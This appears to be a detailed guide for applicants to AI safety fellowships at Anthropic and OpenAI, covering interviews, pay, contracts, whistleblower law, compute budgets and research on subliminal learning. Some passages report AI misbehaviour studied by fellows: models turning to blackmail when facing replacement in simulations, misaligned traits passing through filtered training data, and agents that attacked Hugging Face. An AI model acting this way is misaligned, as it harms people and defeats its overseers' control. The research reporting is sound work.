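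The physics student may find the class-based format harder than her years of Python suggest, because scientists often write scripts that run once from top to bottom. One candidate from outside computer science said the format was challenging. The student would probably benefit from building two or three small programs under a time limit.

A high score doesn't guarantee an interview. Anthropic told candidates that it would consider the score alongside their application and references, and the person who missed the last level had scored above the stated minimum. At MATS, yeedrag put the average score at 540 and knew of people who got in with 480 or 500, while most applicants with full marks were rejected.

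### The live technical interviews

In September 2025, Anthropic told candidates to expect three rounds by video call after the test: two 55-minute coding interviews and the research discussion.

The first coding interview required only the core features of Python. In the equivalent interview in early 2025, a blogger had an hour to solve one puzzle of medium difficulty, and thought it easier than interviews at the largest technology companies.

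For the second, candidates work with a language model in Google Colab, an online notebook for running code. In Exponent's *AI Safety Fellow Interview Experience*, one candidate describes starting with 20 to 30 lines of Python and two unfinished functions. The task was to complete a step of inference (running a trained model to get an answer) so that the output had the right form. Anthropic told the candidate beforehand to check that the notebook and its processor worked, and didn't allow help from a language model.

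Someone who has only used chatbots, or software that hides how a model generates text, would probably struggle here. A good way to prepare is to write the loop that picks each next word for a small open model, adds it to the text and decides when to stop. It can also help candidates to keep explaining their reasoning. In the Astra interview, yeedrag had only about seven minutes for the coding problem and didn't finish it, but described the solution aloud, and the interviewer seemed satisfied.

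Anthropic shortened its process during 2025. Early in the year, the rounds after the online test took more than seven hours, including a five-hour take-home assignment, a review of it, and an hour on cultural fit. The three rounds of September 2025 took just over two hours. The shorter version is easier for someone with a job, but it leaves out the assignment, in which candidates investigated a model and presented their results, as a fellow would. Constellation still included such a task when yeedrag applied to Astra, giving applicants five hours to form hypotheses, run experiments and prepare a 30-minute presentation.

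The rounds may still vary. The London candidate in Glassdoor's *Fellowship Interview* (2026) described four or five in-person interviews, but received no offer and doesn't say how many of those interviews took place. The best guide is the email that Anthropic or Constellation sends before each round. The Exponent candidate found these emails clear.

### The research discussion

Candidates spend 15 minutes with an Anthropic researcher, suggesting ideas in response to open questions. Anthropic asked the Exponent candidate how to align a model with its intended objectives and prevent harmful behavior, and said there was no right answer. The interviewer gave so little feedback that the candidate couldn't tell whether to continue with an idea or drop it.

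The blogger failed the interview with the head of alignment, who asked two questions that required some experience of how language models behave and a little imagination. The blogger spent about three minutes silently searching for relevant mathematics, and thought of plenty of ideas on a walk afterwards. Anthropic canceled the remaining interviews.

Judging by these accounts, a candidate does better to offer several rough ideas than to wait for one good one. If asked how to find out whether a model is hiding something it knows, she could suggest training a small model to keep a secret, then trying to get the secret out by questioning the model directly, pressuring it, and examining its internal calculations. She could say which method she expects to fail and what result would change her mind. If she notices a flaw in her plan, she can point it out and propose another plan.

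The Exponent candidate recommends reading Anthropic's safety research beforehand and preparing ideas of one's own. Practising with a friend who has agreed not to react may also help.

People who need time to think are at a disadvantage here, and some of them are good researchers. A longer task, such as the weekend project Neel Nanda sets for his MATS stream, may suit them better.

### Matching with a mentor

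Anthropic matches fellows with mentors after accepting them, whereas mentors in the outside programs usually help decide who gets an offer. Anthropic applicants therefore don't have to persuade a particular researcher, but they may accept the fellowship without knowing their project.

Mentors may still have some influence earlier, since the Exponent candidate had their research discussion with a potential mentor. Once Anthropic's mentors pitch their projects, a fellow has to judge which one she can make progress on in four months. yeedrag, who had offers from several programs, advised SPAR applicants not to pick only projects with famous mentors, and that advice is reasonable for Anthropic fellows too.

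### What each company looks for

Google's student posts are included here for comparison.

| Program | Firm requirements | Helpful | Not required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Fellows Program | Fluent Python | Machine-learning experiments, work with language models, open-source projects | PhD, machine-learning experience, papers |
| OpenAI Residency, 2026 | Very strong programming; linear algebra, probability, statistics and calculus; ability to carry out complex projects alone | Competition awards, notable projects, self-study in machine learning | Formal credentials |
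| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | References | Research ability, technical judgment, a record of getting things done | Particular credentials |
| Google student posts | Enrolment in a degree; experience in an area of computer science | Papers, earlier research posts | Papers, for student researchers |

All these companies say they will consider people without the usual credentials, but these still help. Rumage notes that experience related to a workstream improves an applicant's chances at Anthropic. OpenAI said it valued "trajectory over any particular archetype" for the Residency, yet it suggested showing ability through Olympiads and hackathons, which few newcomers to AI have entered.

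The physics student's mathematics would help her most at the Residency, which formally requires it. Her programming would probably be her weak point there and at Anthropic. Her research record would matter more at the Safety Fellowship.

### Visas, location and time

Anthropic doesn't sponsor visas for fellows. During the pilot, it was willing to consider people outside the United States and the UK case by case, but it has since become less flexible about location. Applicants who can't get permission to work in the United States, the UK or Canada are therefore ineligible, however well they do on the tests.

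A foreign student in the United States on an F-1 visa can sometimes work full time in a job related to her degree, if her university approves. Constellation accepts this permission and J-1 exchange visas for Astra, as OpenAI did for its Safety Fellowship. Anthropic's fellows aren't employees, so a student can ask her university's international office whether her permission covers that program before she applies.

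Applicants also need free time, both to apply and to attend a full-time program. One applicant, yeedrag, spent about 60 hours applying to seven programs, including 22 on MATS and 15.5 on Astra, where the MATS coding score could be reused. Someone with children and a demanding job may not have that much time.

Applicants can also face long waits. One Anthropic candidate waited a month for the coding test, while another finished the interviews in three weeks. OpenAI closed applications for its Safety Fellowship on 3 May and promised decisions by 25 July, about 12 weeks later. Successful applicants then had seven weeks to leave a job and, if they wanted to work in Berkeley, to move there.

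### Acceptance rates

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published both the number of applicants and the number of places or offers for a current program, so the acceptance rates that circulate among applicants are guesses.

OpenAI's former Scholars program is one of the few with figures for both applicants and admissions. For the 2019 class, OpenAI planned 6 to 10 places and accepted eight of a reported 550 applicants, or 1.5 percent. This rate is a poor guide to today's programs because the Scholars program did not require experience in machine learning.

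MATS is a better comparison because its applicants want much the same work. It made about 120 offers for summer 2026, to 5.5 percent of all applicants and 11 percent of those whom mentors considered after early screening. The odds also depend on the stream.

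## Reading the offer: pay, legal status and the right to publish

In the round that closed in August 2025, Anthropic planned to give successful applicants a week to accept an offer, though it invited anyone who needed more time to ask. Pay is the easiest part of an offer to compare, because the companies tell applicants much less about who would employ them and what they would be free to publish.

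### Pay

These are US terms. The resident's pay is from 2025. The weekly pay for Google's PhD students is its advertised yearly rate divided by 52, and the length of its posts is from Google DeepMind's 2025–2026 cycle.

| Post | Weeks | Pay per week | Total | Benefits | Employer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic safety fellow | About 17 | $3,850 | 17 × $3,850 = $65,450 | Health insurance and a retirement plan on the 2025 list | An outside partner, in 2025 |
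| OpenAI Safety Fellow | 21 | $3,850 | 21 × $3,850 = $80,850 | No insurance in the reposted terms | Not stated |
| OpenAI resident | 26 | About $4,040 | $210,000 ÷ 2 = $105,000 | Full employee benefits, moving costs | OpenAI |
| Google student researcher (PhD) | 12 to 24 | About $2,270 to $3,020 | About $27,200 to $72,500 | Health, dental and vision insurance, sick leave, paid holidays | Google |

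Exame and Scholars World, a scholarship website that reposted the terms, report that OpenAI's fellows receive $3,850 a week. OpenAI's announced dates cover 21 full working weeks. Rounding to 20 weeks gives a total of $77,000, and multiplying a monthly rate by five gives about $83,400. An unpaid week in December would reduce the total by a week's pay.

A resident earned about 5 percent more per week than a fellow does. The resident's total pay was higher mostly because the residency was longer, and the resident's benefits probably matter more than the difference in weekly pay.

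Yearly rates can mislead people comparing short posts. In August 2025, Anthropic listed an annual salary of $109,200, or 52 weeks at $2,100, but promised only about two months of work, worth roughly $18,000. Fellows would learn in mid-December whether they could stay for another four months. It's safer to budget on the guaranteed pay alone.

Anthropic has a better-paid option for senior people, a residency aimed at professors in quantitative subjects, technical founders and staff-level engineers. It requires no background in machine learning, and applications are open until 22 November 2026. Placements last six weeks, three months or six months and pay at a rate of $350,000 to $500,000 a year, so even the shortest would pay about $40,000 to $58,000. A professor considering the Fellows Program would do well to look at the residency first, and to ask who would employ her there too.

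### Who employs the fellow

In the pilot, Anthropic didn't employ the fellows itself or explain who would, if anyone. In the August 2025 listing, it told US applicants that a "third-party talent partner", which it didn't name, would hire them, and that they might get benefits through an employer of record. An employer of record is the legal employer and runs the payroll while another organization directs the work.

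Anthropic still uses this arrangement in at least one other program. According to *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow*, its listing for philosophers, economists and lawyers, fellows work through an employer of record and Anthropic does not employ them directly. The listing for the mid-2026 safety cohorts no longer mentioned an outside employer. Constellation handled the applications, but that doesn't necessarily mean it signs the contracts or pays the fellows.

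Anthropic publishes employment details for Claude Corps that safety applicants have to ask for. CodePath employs the fellows and handles payroll and tax forms, while the nonprofit that hosts each fellow directs the daily work.

OpenAI's safety fellows have even less information about who employs them. The reposted terms cover the stipend, workspace and visa routes but don't name an employer, and the Constellation address given for questions isn't enough to identify one.

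The organization named in the contract is one of the first things to check. If it isn't the lab, a fellow can ask which of the two could end her fellowship, and which handles late pay or complaints about her mentor.

### Taxes, benefits and visas

In the United States, an employee pays 7.65 percent of her wages toward Social Security and Medicare, and her employer pays the same amount. An independent contractor pays both halves. On a stipend of $65,450, the employee would pay about $5,000 and the contractor about $9,200, although the contractor can deduct half of that from her taxable income. Many students on F-1 visas are exempt from these contributions during their first five years in the country.

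The word "stipend" doesn't determine which rules apply. If the employer plans to send a W-2, the form for reporting wages, it will withhold tax from each payment. If it plans to send a 1099, the usual form for contractors, it normally won't, and the fellow has to set aside money for tax herself. She can ask which form the employer will send before she accepts.

Employment through a partner can still come with good benefits. In 2025 Anthropic listed medical, dental and vision insurance, a health savings account and a 401(k) retirement plan for its US fellows. The list didn't include equity, a share in the company's value. Permanent staff at the labs often receive much of their pay in equity. A resident is on the lab's own payroll, so she should ask whether she would get any and how long she'd have to stay to keep it.

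Visas depend heavily on the legal employer, because the employer has to file the papers in most work visa categories. Anthropic said in its August 2025 listing that it could support fellows on F-1 student visas, and OpenAI later said the same. The student's university has to approve such work and would want to know the employer's name.

A lab decides whether a fellow gets internal access separately from whether she is an employee. Anthropic gives its conceptual reasoning fellows internal evaluation tools even though another organization employs them. A fellow who needs a particular system for her project should get a written promise of access, whatever her legal status.

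### A hard case under California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It bars developers of the models trained with the most computing power from retaliating against certain employees who report serious risks, and from using contracts that would prevent such reports. The law could matter, for example, to a fellow in Berkeley who is employed by a partner organization and comes to believe that Anthropic is hiding a serious danger in one of its models.

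The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has broken the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Roughly, a catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident in which a model contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of damage. She can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee with the power to investigate. The list doesn't include journalists or outside safety organizations such as METR.

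SB 53 defines a covered employee as "an employee responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Our fellow probably isn't one. The partner employs her, but the definition doesn't specify whose employee the person must be, so a lawyer could argue that Anthropic jointly employs her because its staff direct her work. Even if a court agreed, she would still have to show that she was responsible for the risk, and a fellow writing a paper about an open model is not. An OpenAI resident would meet the employment requirement but might well not meet the responsibility requirement, unless she had joined a team that handles these risks.

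The history of the law also counts against her. In 2024 California's legislators passed a broader bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. Its whistleblower section covered contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on the risk of critical harm. Since legislators had included outsiders before, a court might reasonably conclude that they left them out of SB 53 on purpose. No court seems to have ruled on this yet.

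Older California law would give her some protection. Employers there can't retaliate against an employee for telling the authorities about something she reasonably believes is illegal, so the partner couldn't lawfully fire her for that. It is much less clear that the law would stop Anthropic from refusing her an extension or a job, which would hurt her most. It also doesn't cover reports of dangers that break no law. Fellows who work remotely from other states may not be able to rely on California's labor laws at all.

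A fellow doing the same work in London would have better whistleblower protection. Britain's Employment Rights Act 1996 extends its whistleblowing definition of a worker to people whom one organization supplies to another, and to some people in work experience or training who have no employment contract. They can report a danger to any individual's health or safety, without having to show that 50 people are at risk. But British law restricts who can receive the report and sets strict conditions for going to the press.

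British courts have also considered whether a trainee can have two employers. Chris Day, a junior doctor, raised concerns about staffing in an intensive care unit. A hospital trust employed him, while another body, Health Education England, ran his training and arranged his placements. In 2017 the Court of Appeal held that the training body could count as his employer for whistleblowing purposes if it had played a substantial part in setting his terms. Anthropic sets the stipend, hours and length of its fellowships, so a London fellow could make a similar argument against it.

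### Confidentiality, publication and ownership

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published the agreement that its fellows sign. An applicant should ask for it before accepting, along with any policy it refers to. Both companies say they expect fellows to produce public research, but Anthropic describes a public output as "the goal". If a paper embarrassed the company, the fellow's right to publish it would depend on the contract.

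The definition of confidential information deserves the closest reading. If it covers only what the lab tells a fellow, she can still publish her own experiments on an open model. If it also covers everything she develops during the program, she needs permission to publish her own results. A fair clause excludes anything that was already public or that she knew beforehand. Whatever the contract says, US federal law protects people, including contractors, who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law.

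Many agreements between universities and companies give the company 30 to 60 days to review a manuscript and ask for the removal of its confidential information. Sixty days is half of a 17-week program, so a fellow could ask for a two-week limit, with silence counting as approval, and for a clause that limits objections to confidential material. A clause saying only "Anthropic may review publications" would be much worse for her, since it sets no deadline and doesn't limit the reasons for refusal. Employees such as Google's student researchers normally have to accept the company's internal review.

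When a partner employs the fellow, US copyright law normally gives the partner ownership of the code she writes as part of her job, unless the contract passes it to the lab or back to her. Fellows may not mind who owns the code as long as they can publish it as open source and keep working on it in their next job, so the contract should give them both rights. A PhD student on leave should also check whether her university claims any of the work.

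Short programs also need a clear clause about ending early. The terms that Scholars World reposted name 16 potential mentors for OpenAI's fellows, including Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, two of the researchers OpenAI has since fired. A fellow whose mentor leaves needs to know whether her stipend continues and who would find her another mentor.

### Non-disparagement and the 2024 dispute

A non-disparagement clause forbids someone to criticize a company, even if the criticism is true and reveals no secrets. In May 2024, days after Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left OpenAI, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the company had asked departing employees to sign an agreement that barred them from ever criticizing it or acknowledging that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose equity that had already vested. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on *AI 2027*, had refused to sign and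 expected to lose equity worth most of his family's wealth.

Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he was embarrassed by the provision and hadn't known about it. Piper then published details from company documents, some signed by senior executives, including Altman. The documents allowed OpenAI to cancel equity or exclude former employees from the share sales where staff could turn it into cash. In two cases Vox reviewed, people had seven days to sign the long exit agreement.

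Within a week of the first article, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed, and released them from the non-disparagement clauses unless the obligation was mutual. It also said it was removing the clauses from its standard exit papers. That July, whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements had discouraged staff from speaking to regulators. The company said its policy protected employees' right to make such disclosures.

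Anthropic had also used non-disparagement clauses, though less harshly. In July 2024 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and one of OpenAI's first Fellows, wrote that the company had routinely put them in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said Anthropic had never tied them to equity and was now removing them. He added that people who had already signed were free to say so, and that Anthropic wouldn't enforce the clauses against anyone who raised safety concerns.

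Fellows without equity have none to lose, whereas OpenAI's staff could have lost theirs. A company could still ask fellows to sign a similar agreement in return for an extension or a final payment, when they'd have little time to consider it. The 2024 promises covered the companies' agreements with their own staff, but a partner that employs fellows may use its own standard contract. It is worth searching that contract for "disparage" and for any promise to sign further documents at the end.

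### Working for a competitor afterwards

California won't enforce most agreements that stop people from working for a competitor, even those signed in another state. A fellow or resident who lives there can normally move from one lab to another. She still can't take confidential information with her, and if her contract defines that information broadly, a new employer could be nervous about putting her on similar research.

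British courts will enforce a noncompete clause if it is reasonable and protects a legitimate interest. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had kept some of its UK staff from joining competitors for up to a year while continuing to pay them. Students on short posts seem unlikely to face this restriction, but anyone going to London should check the contract for it and ask whether the company would pay them while it applied.

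The terms of use for AI models may also limit what fellows can do. OpenAI and Anthropic have both barred customers from using their models' output to develop competing models. A fellow who trains a small open model on Claude's answers, as many safety experiments require, should find out whether her agreement permits it and whether she could take that model to a rival lab.

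## Planning a project within the models, compute and mentoring provided

A fellow at Anthropic has about 17 weeks to choose a question, answer it and write up the result. She can usually recover from a failed experiment in that time. Recovering from a question she can't answer with the available models is much harder, so it makes sense to confirm which models she can use before choosing one.

### Which questions outsiders can answer

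In the 2024 pilot, Anthropic required every project to use public APIs and open-source models. By the round that closed in January 2026, it had loosened this slightly, saying fellows would "primarily use external infrastructure". That allows exceptions, but planning a project around one would be risky. OpenAI makes no such allowance for its safety fellows, though it offers them "other resources as appropriate" besides API credits.

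Open models and APIs suit different kinds of research. A fellow can download an open model, retrain it and examine its internal calculations, but it will usually be less capable than the best commercial models. She can test those stronger models through an API, but she normally sees only their answers.

Anthropic's fellows needed only API access to test whether 16 models from different companies would turn to blackmail when they faced replacement in simulated companies. Other fellows studied whether one model can pass a preference to another through training data that never mentions it, which can be done with an open model. Anthropic reports that the preference passes on only when the two models share the same base model. Fellows can look up which base an open model has, but they often have to guess with commercial models.

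Other questions need internal access. A researcher would need the training data and copies of the model saved between stages to find out which stage of Claude's training made it more likely to flatter people. She would need the weights of an unreleased model to find out whether a lie detector that reads a model's internal calculations will work on a lab's next model.

A fellow can sometimes turn such a question into one about an open model. For the flattery project, she could train a small model in stages, save a copy after each stage, and measure how much each copy flatters. She would learn how flattery can arise, though not whether it arose in Claude that way. If the result is striking, her mentor might repeat the test on Claude, but she has to be able to finish her paper without that test.

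APIs also restrict experiments in less obvious ways. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Anthropic tells developers to leave out the setting that controls how random the word choices of Claude Fable 5.2, its top model, are, and developers can't turn off the model's reasoning. Nobody outside the company can therefore compare Fable 5.2's answers with and without reasoning. A fellow should also record which model gave each answer, because some may come from a fallback model. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) explained that when OpenAI compared its new model with Fable 5.2, Fable's score covered only 113 of 122 tasks because the leaderboard had excluded nine that used a fallback model.

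### Access since the summer of 2026

OpenAI published its rule in April 2026, three months before its agents attacked Hugging Face, so it can't have been a response to that summer's security incidents. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have announced tighter terms for fellows since then. Anthropic's current call for applications describes much the same kinds of project as before, with the same compute budget.

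Outsiders face limits on particular models. In November, Anthropic released Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 but with fewer cybersecurity and biology safeguards. It sells Mythos only to organizations that pass its checks and to some business customers. It also limited the availability of the previous version. A security fellow needs to know whether her program can get her Mythos. If it can't, she will have to use Fable, which will probably block some of her requests, although Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 triggers about 55 percent fewer blocks on legitimate requests than Fable 5.1 did.

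The incidents also matter to anyone whose experiment uses agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps with tools such as a web browser. A fellow would be sensible to keep her agents off the open internet and away from real accounts, and to talk to her mentor before making an exception.

### What $15,000 a month buys

Anthropic's fellows get about $15,000 a month for computing, up from about $10,000 in the pilot. Most spend it on a mix of rented processors and model use.

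The H100, an Nvidia chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, is a common choice for research on open models. The table uses prices from Runpod's *GPU Cloud Pricing* and two market measures from mid-October 2026 that EconoTimes reported in *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). A month has about 730 hours.

| Processor | Price per hour | Hours for $15,000 | Processors running all month |
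|---|---|---|---|
| H100, index of completed rentals | $2.74 | 5,474 | 7.5 |
| H100 PCIe, Runpod | $2.89 | 5,190 | 7.1 |
| H100, median advertised price | $3.53 | 4,249 | 5.8 |
| H100 SXM, Runpod | $4.39 | 3,417 | 4.7 |
| B200, a newer and faster chip, Runpod | $7.99 | 1,877 | 2.6 |

The budget therefore pays for five to seven H100s running day and night, which is plenty for small models. A model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) takes up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so it fits on one chip. A model with 70 billion takes up about 140 gigabytes before training starts, so it needs several chips working together. The SXM version of the H100 is better for that because it has faster links between chips. Eight of them cost about $35 an hour on Runpod, so $15,000 would pay for just under 18 days.

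Companies charge for model use by the token, a unit of text averaging about three-quarters of an English word. Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra both cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. With either model, a fellow could buy 1.875 billion input tokens or 375 million output tokens with the whole month's budget. A question with 2,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens costs 5.6 cents, so the budget covers about 268,000 of them. With Fable, she can double that by using Anthropic's half-price batch service for work that can wait. With OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol, which costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, she could ask more than a million.

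Agents cost much more than single questions because the software normally sends the whole conversation back to the model at every step. If an agent takes 50 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens to the conversation, 500 of them written by the model, the fellow pays for 2.55 million input tokens over the run. On Fable 5.2, the input costs $20.40 and the output costs $1.

She can avoid most of this cost with prompt caching, in which the company stores the earlier conversation and charges less to read it again. Rereading stored text with Fable 5.2 costs $0.20 per million tokens. Anthropic normally charges 25 percent more than the input price to store text for five minutes. At those prices, the same run costs about $2.50, and the monthly budget covers about 6,000 runs instead of 700.

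Using commercial models has become cheaper, but renting processors has not. Anthropic and OpenAI both priced their November flagships 20 percent below the models they replaced. Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, recorded the largest recent cut, to the small model GPT-5.6 Luna in July. The price index for completed H100 rentals rose 4.6 percent in the 30 days to mid-October. A fellow who inherits a budget from last year's project should recalculate it before deciding that an experiment on a commercial model is too expensive.

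It isn't clear how much of their compute budget OpenAI's fellows can use for rented processors or other companies' models, so a fellow whose project depends on retraining an open model should ask before starting.

People without a fellowship have far less. OpenAI offers researchers up to $1,000 in API credits, which last 12 months. At the prices above, that pays for about 18,000 questions to Astra, enough for a small finished project that helps an application. OpenAI reviews requests only four times a year, so applicants need to plan ahead.

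### The cost of one experiment

Suppose a fellow wants to know whether training a model on bad advice about one subject makes it dishonest about others. She collects three sets of bad advice, on medicine, money and law, and three matching sets of good advice as controls. She trains the model on each set five times, with the examples in a different random order each time, because results can vary a good deal between runs and a single run per set wouldn't show whether a difference came from the advice or from chance.

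That makes 30 trained models. Each answers 2,000 test questions, and Fable 5.2 grades the 60,000 answers for honesty. If grading an answer takes 1,500 input tokens and 500 output tokens, it costs 3.2 cents, or 1.6 cents with batch processing. The processor times below are rough estimates and cover both training and answering.

| | 8-billion-parameter model | 70-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
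| Processor-hours per run | 2.5 | 40 (8 chips for 5 hours) |
| Processor-hours for 30 runs | 75 | 1,200 |
| Price per hour | $2.89 | $4.39 |
| Processor cost | $217 | $5,268 |
| Grading | $960 | $960 |
| Total | $1,177 | $6,228 |
| Share of one month's budget | 8 percent | 42 percent |

With the small model, grading costs more than four times as much as training. The fellow could halve the grading cost by using GPT-6.2 Sol at its standard price, but she would first have to grade a couple of hundred answers by hand and check that Sol's grades match hers.

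If she discovers after all 30 runs on the large model that some test questions were in the training data, repeating them brings the total to about $12,500, most of a month's budget. The same mistake with the small model costs less than $1,200. It is therefore better to find mistakes on the small model, and to time one run on the large model before booking the other 29.

Idle chips also use up the budget. A fellow who accidentally leaves eight SXM chips running from Friday evening to Monday morning spends about $2,200.

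Fellows normally spend little in the first weeks and a lot in the third month, so it matters whether unspent money carries over. Anthropic described the pilot's budget as collective, which suggests that fellows with expensive projects could use some of the money that others didn't spend. A fellow planning experiments on a large model should ask whether the budget is still shared.

### Weeks 1 to 6: from a pitch to a first result

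The most attractive idea that Anthropic's mentors pitch may still make a poor project. Before choosing, a fellow can ask the mentor what the smallest useful version of the experiment would be, whether anyone has tried it, and what the paper would report if the result were negative. If they can't think of a small version that the fellow could run within two weeks, another pitch is probably safer.

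Nearly every project starts out too broad. *My reflections on doing a research fellowship* describes a nine-week program in London where the author spent the first three weeks writing out subquestions and outlines, and narrowed them in weekly meetings with a mentor and a research manager. The author concluded, "You simply cannot answer everything you want in nine weeks". A third of a 17-week program would be almost six weeks. Anthropic's fellows do experimental work and can often narrow a question faster by running an experiment.

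Neel Nanda, whose MATS stream trains newcomers in interpretability, wrote in 2025 that he begins research by exploring a problem just to learn about it, before he needs a hypothesis, and tests particular hypotheses later. In the bad-advice project, a fellow might explore by reading a trained model's answers for two days. She might notice that the model has become careless rather than dishonest, and that her honesty test doesn't distinguish the two.

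She could have a first result by the end of the fourth week. Testing one set of bad advice and its control, with two runs each, would take ten processor-hours and cost about $160 including grading. Four runs would be too few to prove anything, but they would give her and her mentor a graph to discuss.

Around the sixth week, they should decide whether to continue. It helps if she has written down beforehand what would make her stop. For example, if the models trained on good advice become just as dishonest, the effect probably comes from retraining in general, and her original idea is wrong. If she stops then, she has 11 weeks for another project, perhaps a pitch she liked but didn't choose, instead of the six she would have after spending another five weeks trying to rescue the idea.

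Newcomers may find it hard to drop a project that their mentor proposed. The mentor has probably abandoned many ideas and may be less attached to this one than the fellow thinks. It helps to ask the mentor directly, for example whether they would start the project today knowing the results so far.

### Weeks 7 to 17: scaling up and writing

If the first result holds, the fellow adds the other datasets, more runs and a larger model. She also tries to prove herself wrong, as Nanda advises. She might test whether the effect remains when she rewords the questions, or whether a different grader gives the same scores. The effect may shrink or vanish. She can still write a useful paper if she can show why, but it will be a different paper and she needs time to write it.

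Many projects that fail at this stage fail because the writing starts too late. Nanda treats writing as part of the research, since a researcher who has to state a claim in one sentence soon sees which evidence is missing. The fellow could draft her main claims and graphs in the tenth week, while there is still time for another experiment, and stop starting new experiments by the thirteenth. That leaves about four weeks for the paper, including any company review.

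Meetings with the mentor are also limited. In the pilot, Anthropic promised weekly research meetings and discussions over Slack. Weekly meetings give a fellow about 17 conversations over the program, and she can lose a week each time she saves a decision for the next one. She'll get more from a meeting if, the day before, she sends the mentor a graph and the choice she wants to make, so that they can spend the hour on that choice. She can settle small questions over Slack or on her own.

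### What coding agents change

Coding agents such as Claude Code can now write much of the software for a project like this, including the code for training, grading and graphs. The physics student considered earlier, who has never built a large program, could probably start her first four runs within days. Anthropic seems to expect some newcomers to work this way already, since its Conceptual Reasoning Fellowship has a Claude Code requirement.

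Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have measured how much more its fellows finish with AI tools, and fellows' own impressions would be weak evidence. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced software developers took 19 percent longer on tasks when they could use AI, yet believed it had made them about 20 percent faster. The tools have improved so much since then that the slowdown is a poor guide to 2026, but the developers' mistake about their own speed is still a reason to be cautious about self-reported gains.

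Coding agents don't make models train faster or mentors reply sooner, and they add the work of checking their code. An agent can write a grading script that runs without errors but measures the wrong thing, for instance by letting the grader see which dataset a model was trained on. The fellow may not notice, because she didn't write the code. She can catch many such errors by reading 50 graded answers herself before she trusts any average.

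When code is quick to write, it is also easy to run too many experiments. If a fellow tries 20 variations that make no real difference, and counts as a finding any result that would arise by chance less than 5 percent of the time, she has a 64 percent chance of at least one false positive. She can guard against this by repeating the promising variation with fresh runs and new test questions before showing it to her mentor.

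Coding tools cost money too. If a coding session costs about as much as the 50-step run described above, 20 sessions every working day come to roughly $1,100 a month. A fellow should find out whether the program pays for this separately or takes it out of her compute budget.

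## What Anthropic fellows have produced

Anthropic highlights a handful of past projects when it recruits fellows, and these are probably among the program's best. Outside researchers have had time to test several of them, and two of the results now look narrower than they did at first.

### Subliminal learning

Developers often train a new model on text an existing model wrote, a practice called distillation. They normally filter out anything unwanted first. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and their colleagues studied whether a trait could still pass from one model to another through text that never mentions it.

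The researchers told one model, the teacher, that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any reply that contained anything but numbers and fine-tuned a second model, the student, by training it further on the rest. When asked for its favorite animal, the student chose owls more than 60 percent of the time, against a baseline of about 12 percent, according to a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news, *Nature Study Finds ‘Subliminal Learning’ Lets LLMs Inherit Hidden Traits*.

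Student models also picked up traits from code and written reasoning. Anthropic says that misaligned behavior passed to them in the same way, despite rigorous filtering. The effect requires teacher and student to share a base model, so a company that trains a model on the output of its own earlier models may face more risk than one that uses a competitor's.

Nature published the study in 2026. Cloud and his co-authors acknowledged that favorite animals and trees are simple traits and that they didn't know how the transmission worked, according to Nature Asia's summary. A researcher at FAR.AI, a safety research organization, told Live Science that the result was another reminder of how little developers understand about training powerful models safely.

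In June 2026 two groups offered explanations, and both tied the effect in open models to a cheap form of fine-tuning. Retraining every weight in a model is expensive, so researchers often use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. They freeze each original weight matrix, W₀, and train only a correction made of two thin matrices, B and A:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

The rank, r, is the width of the thin matrices, and α sets the size of the correction. At a low rank, training can push the model in only a few directions at once, so a student learning to imitate the teacher's numbers may also pick up something else.

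Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that subliminal learning grew stronger as the LoRA rank increased, up to a point, and then faded. A preference for cats passed best at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64, and the effect disappeared when they retrained the whole model. The original team had used rank 8 for its open model and found the effect for only four animals, so in one respect it had underestimated how common the effect is.

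The result also depended on text unrelated to animals. Many chat models start from a hidden introduction, such as a line telling the model that it is Qwen. At rank 32, students trained with this line chose wolves about 50 percent of the time when the test included it, but only about 13 percent of the time when it didn't. The untrained model chose them about 9 percent of the time.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, worked out what the student learns. Telling the teacher model that it loves owls shifts its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, in a fairly constant direction. Researchers call this a steering vector, because adding it to the activations changes the model's behavior. A student that trains on the teacher's output learns nearly the same shift. When Blank and colleagues removed the shift from the teacher,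 the student picked up almost none of the preference. Neel Nanda and Arthur Conmy, who both supervise MATS streams, co-wrote the paper.

Different models represent the same concept along different directions, so one model's numbers do little to steer another. This would explain why the effect requires a shared base model. This account also helps predict which traits will pass to a student. Blank and colleagues tried 16 animals. For four of them, adding the animal's vector directly never changed the model's stated preference, and none of those four preferences passed to a student.

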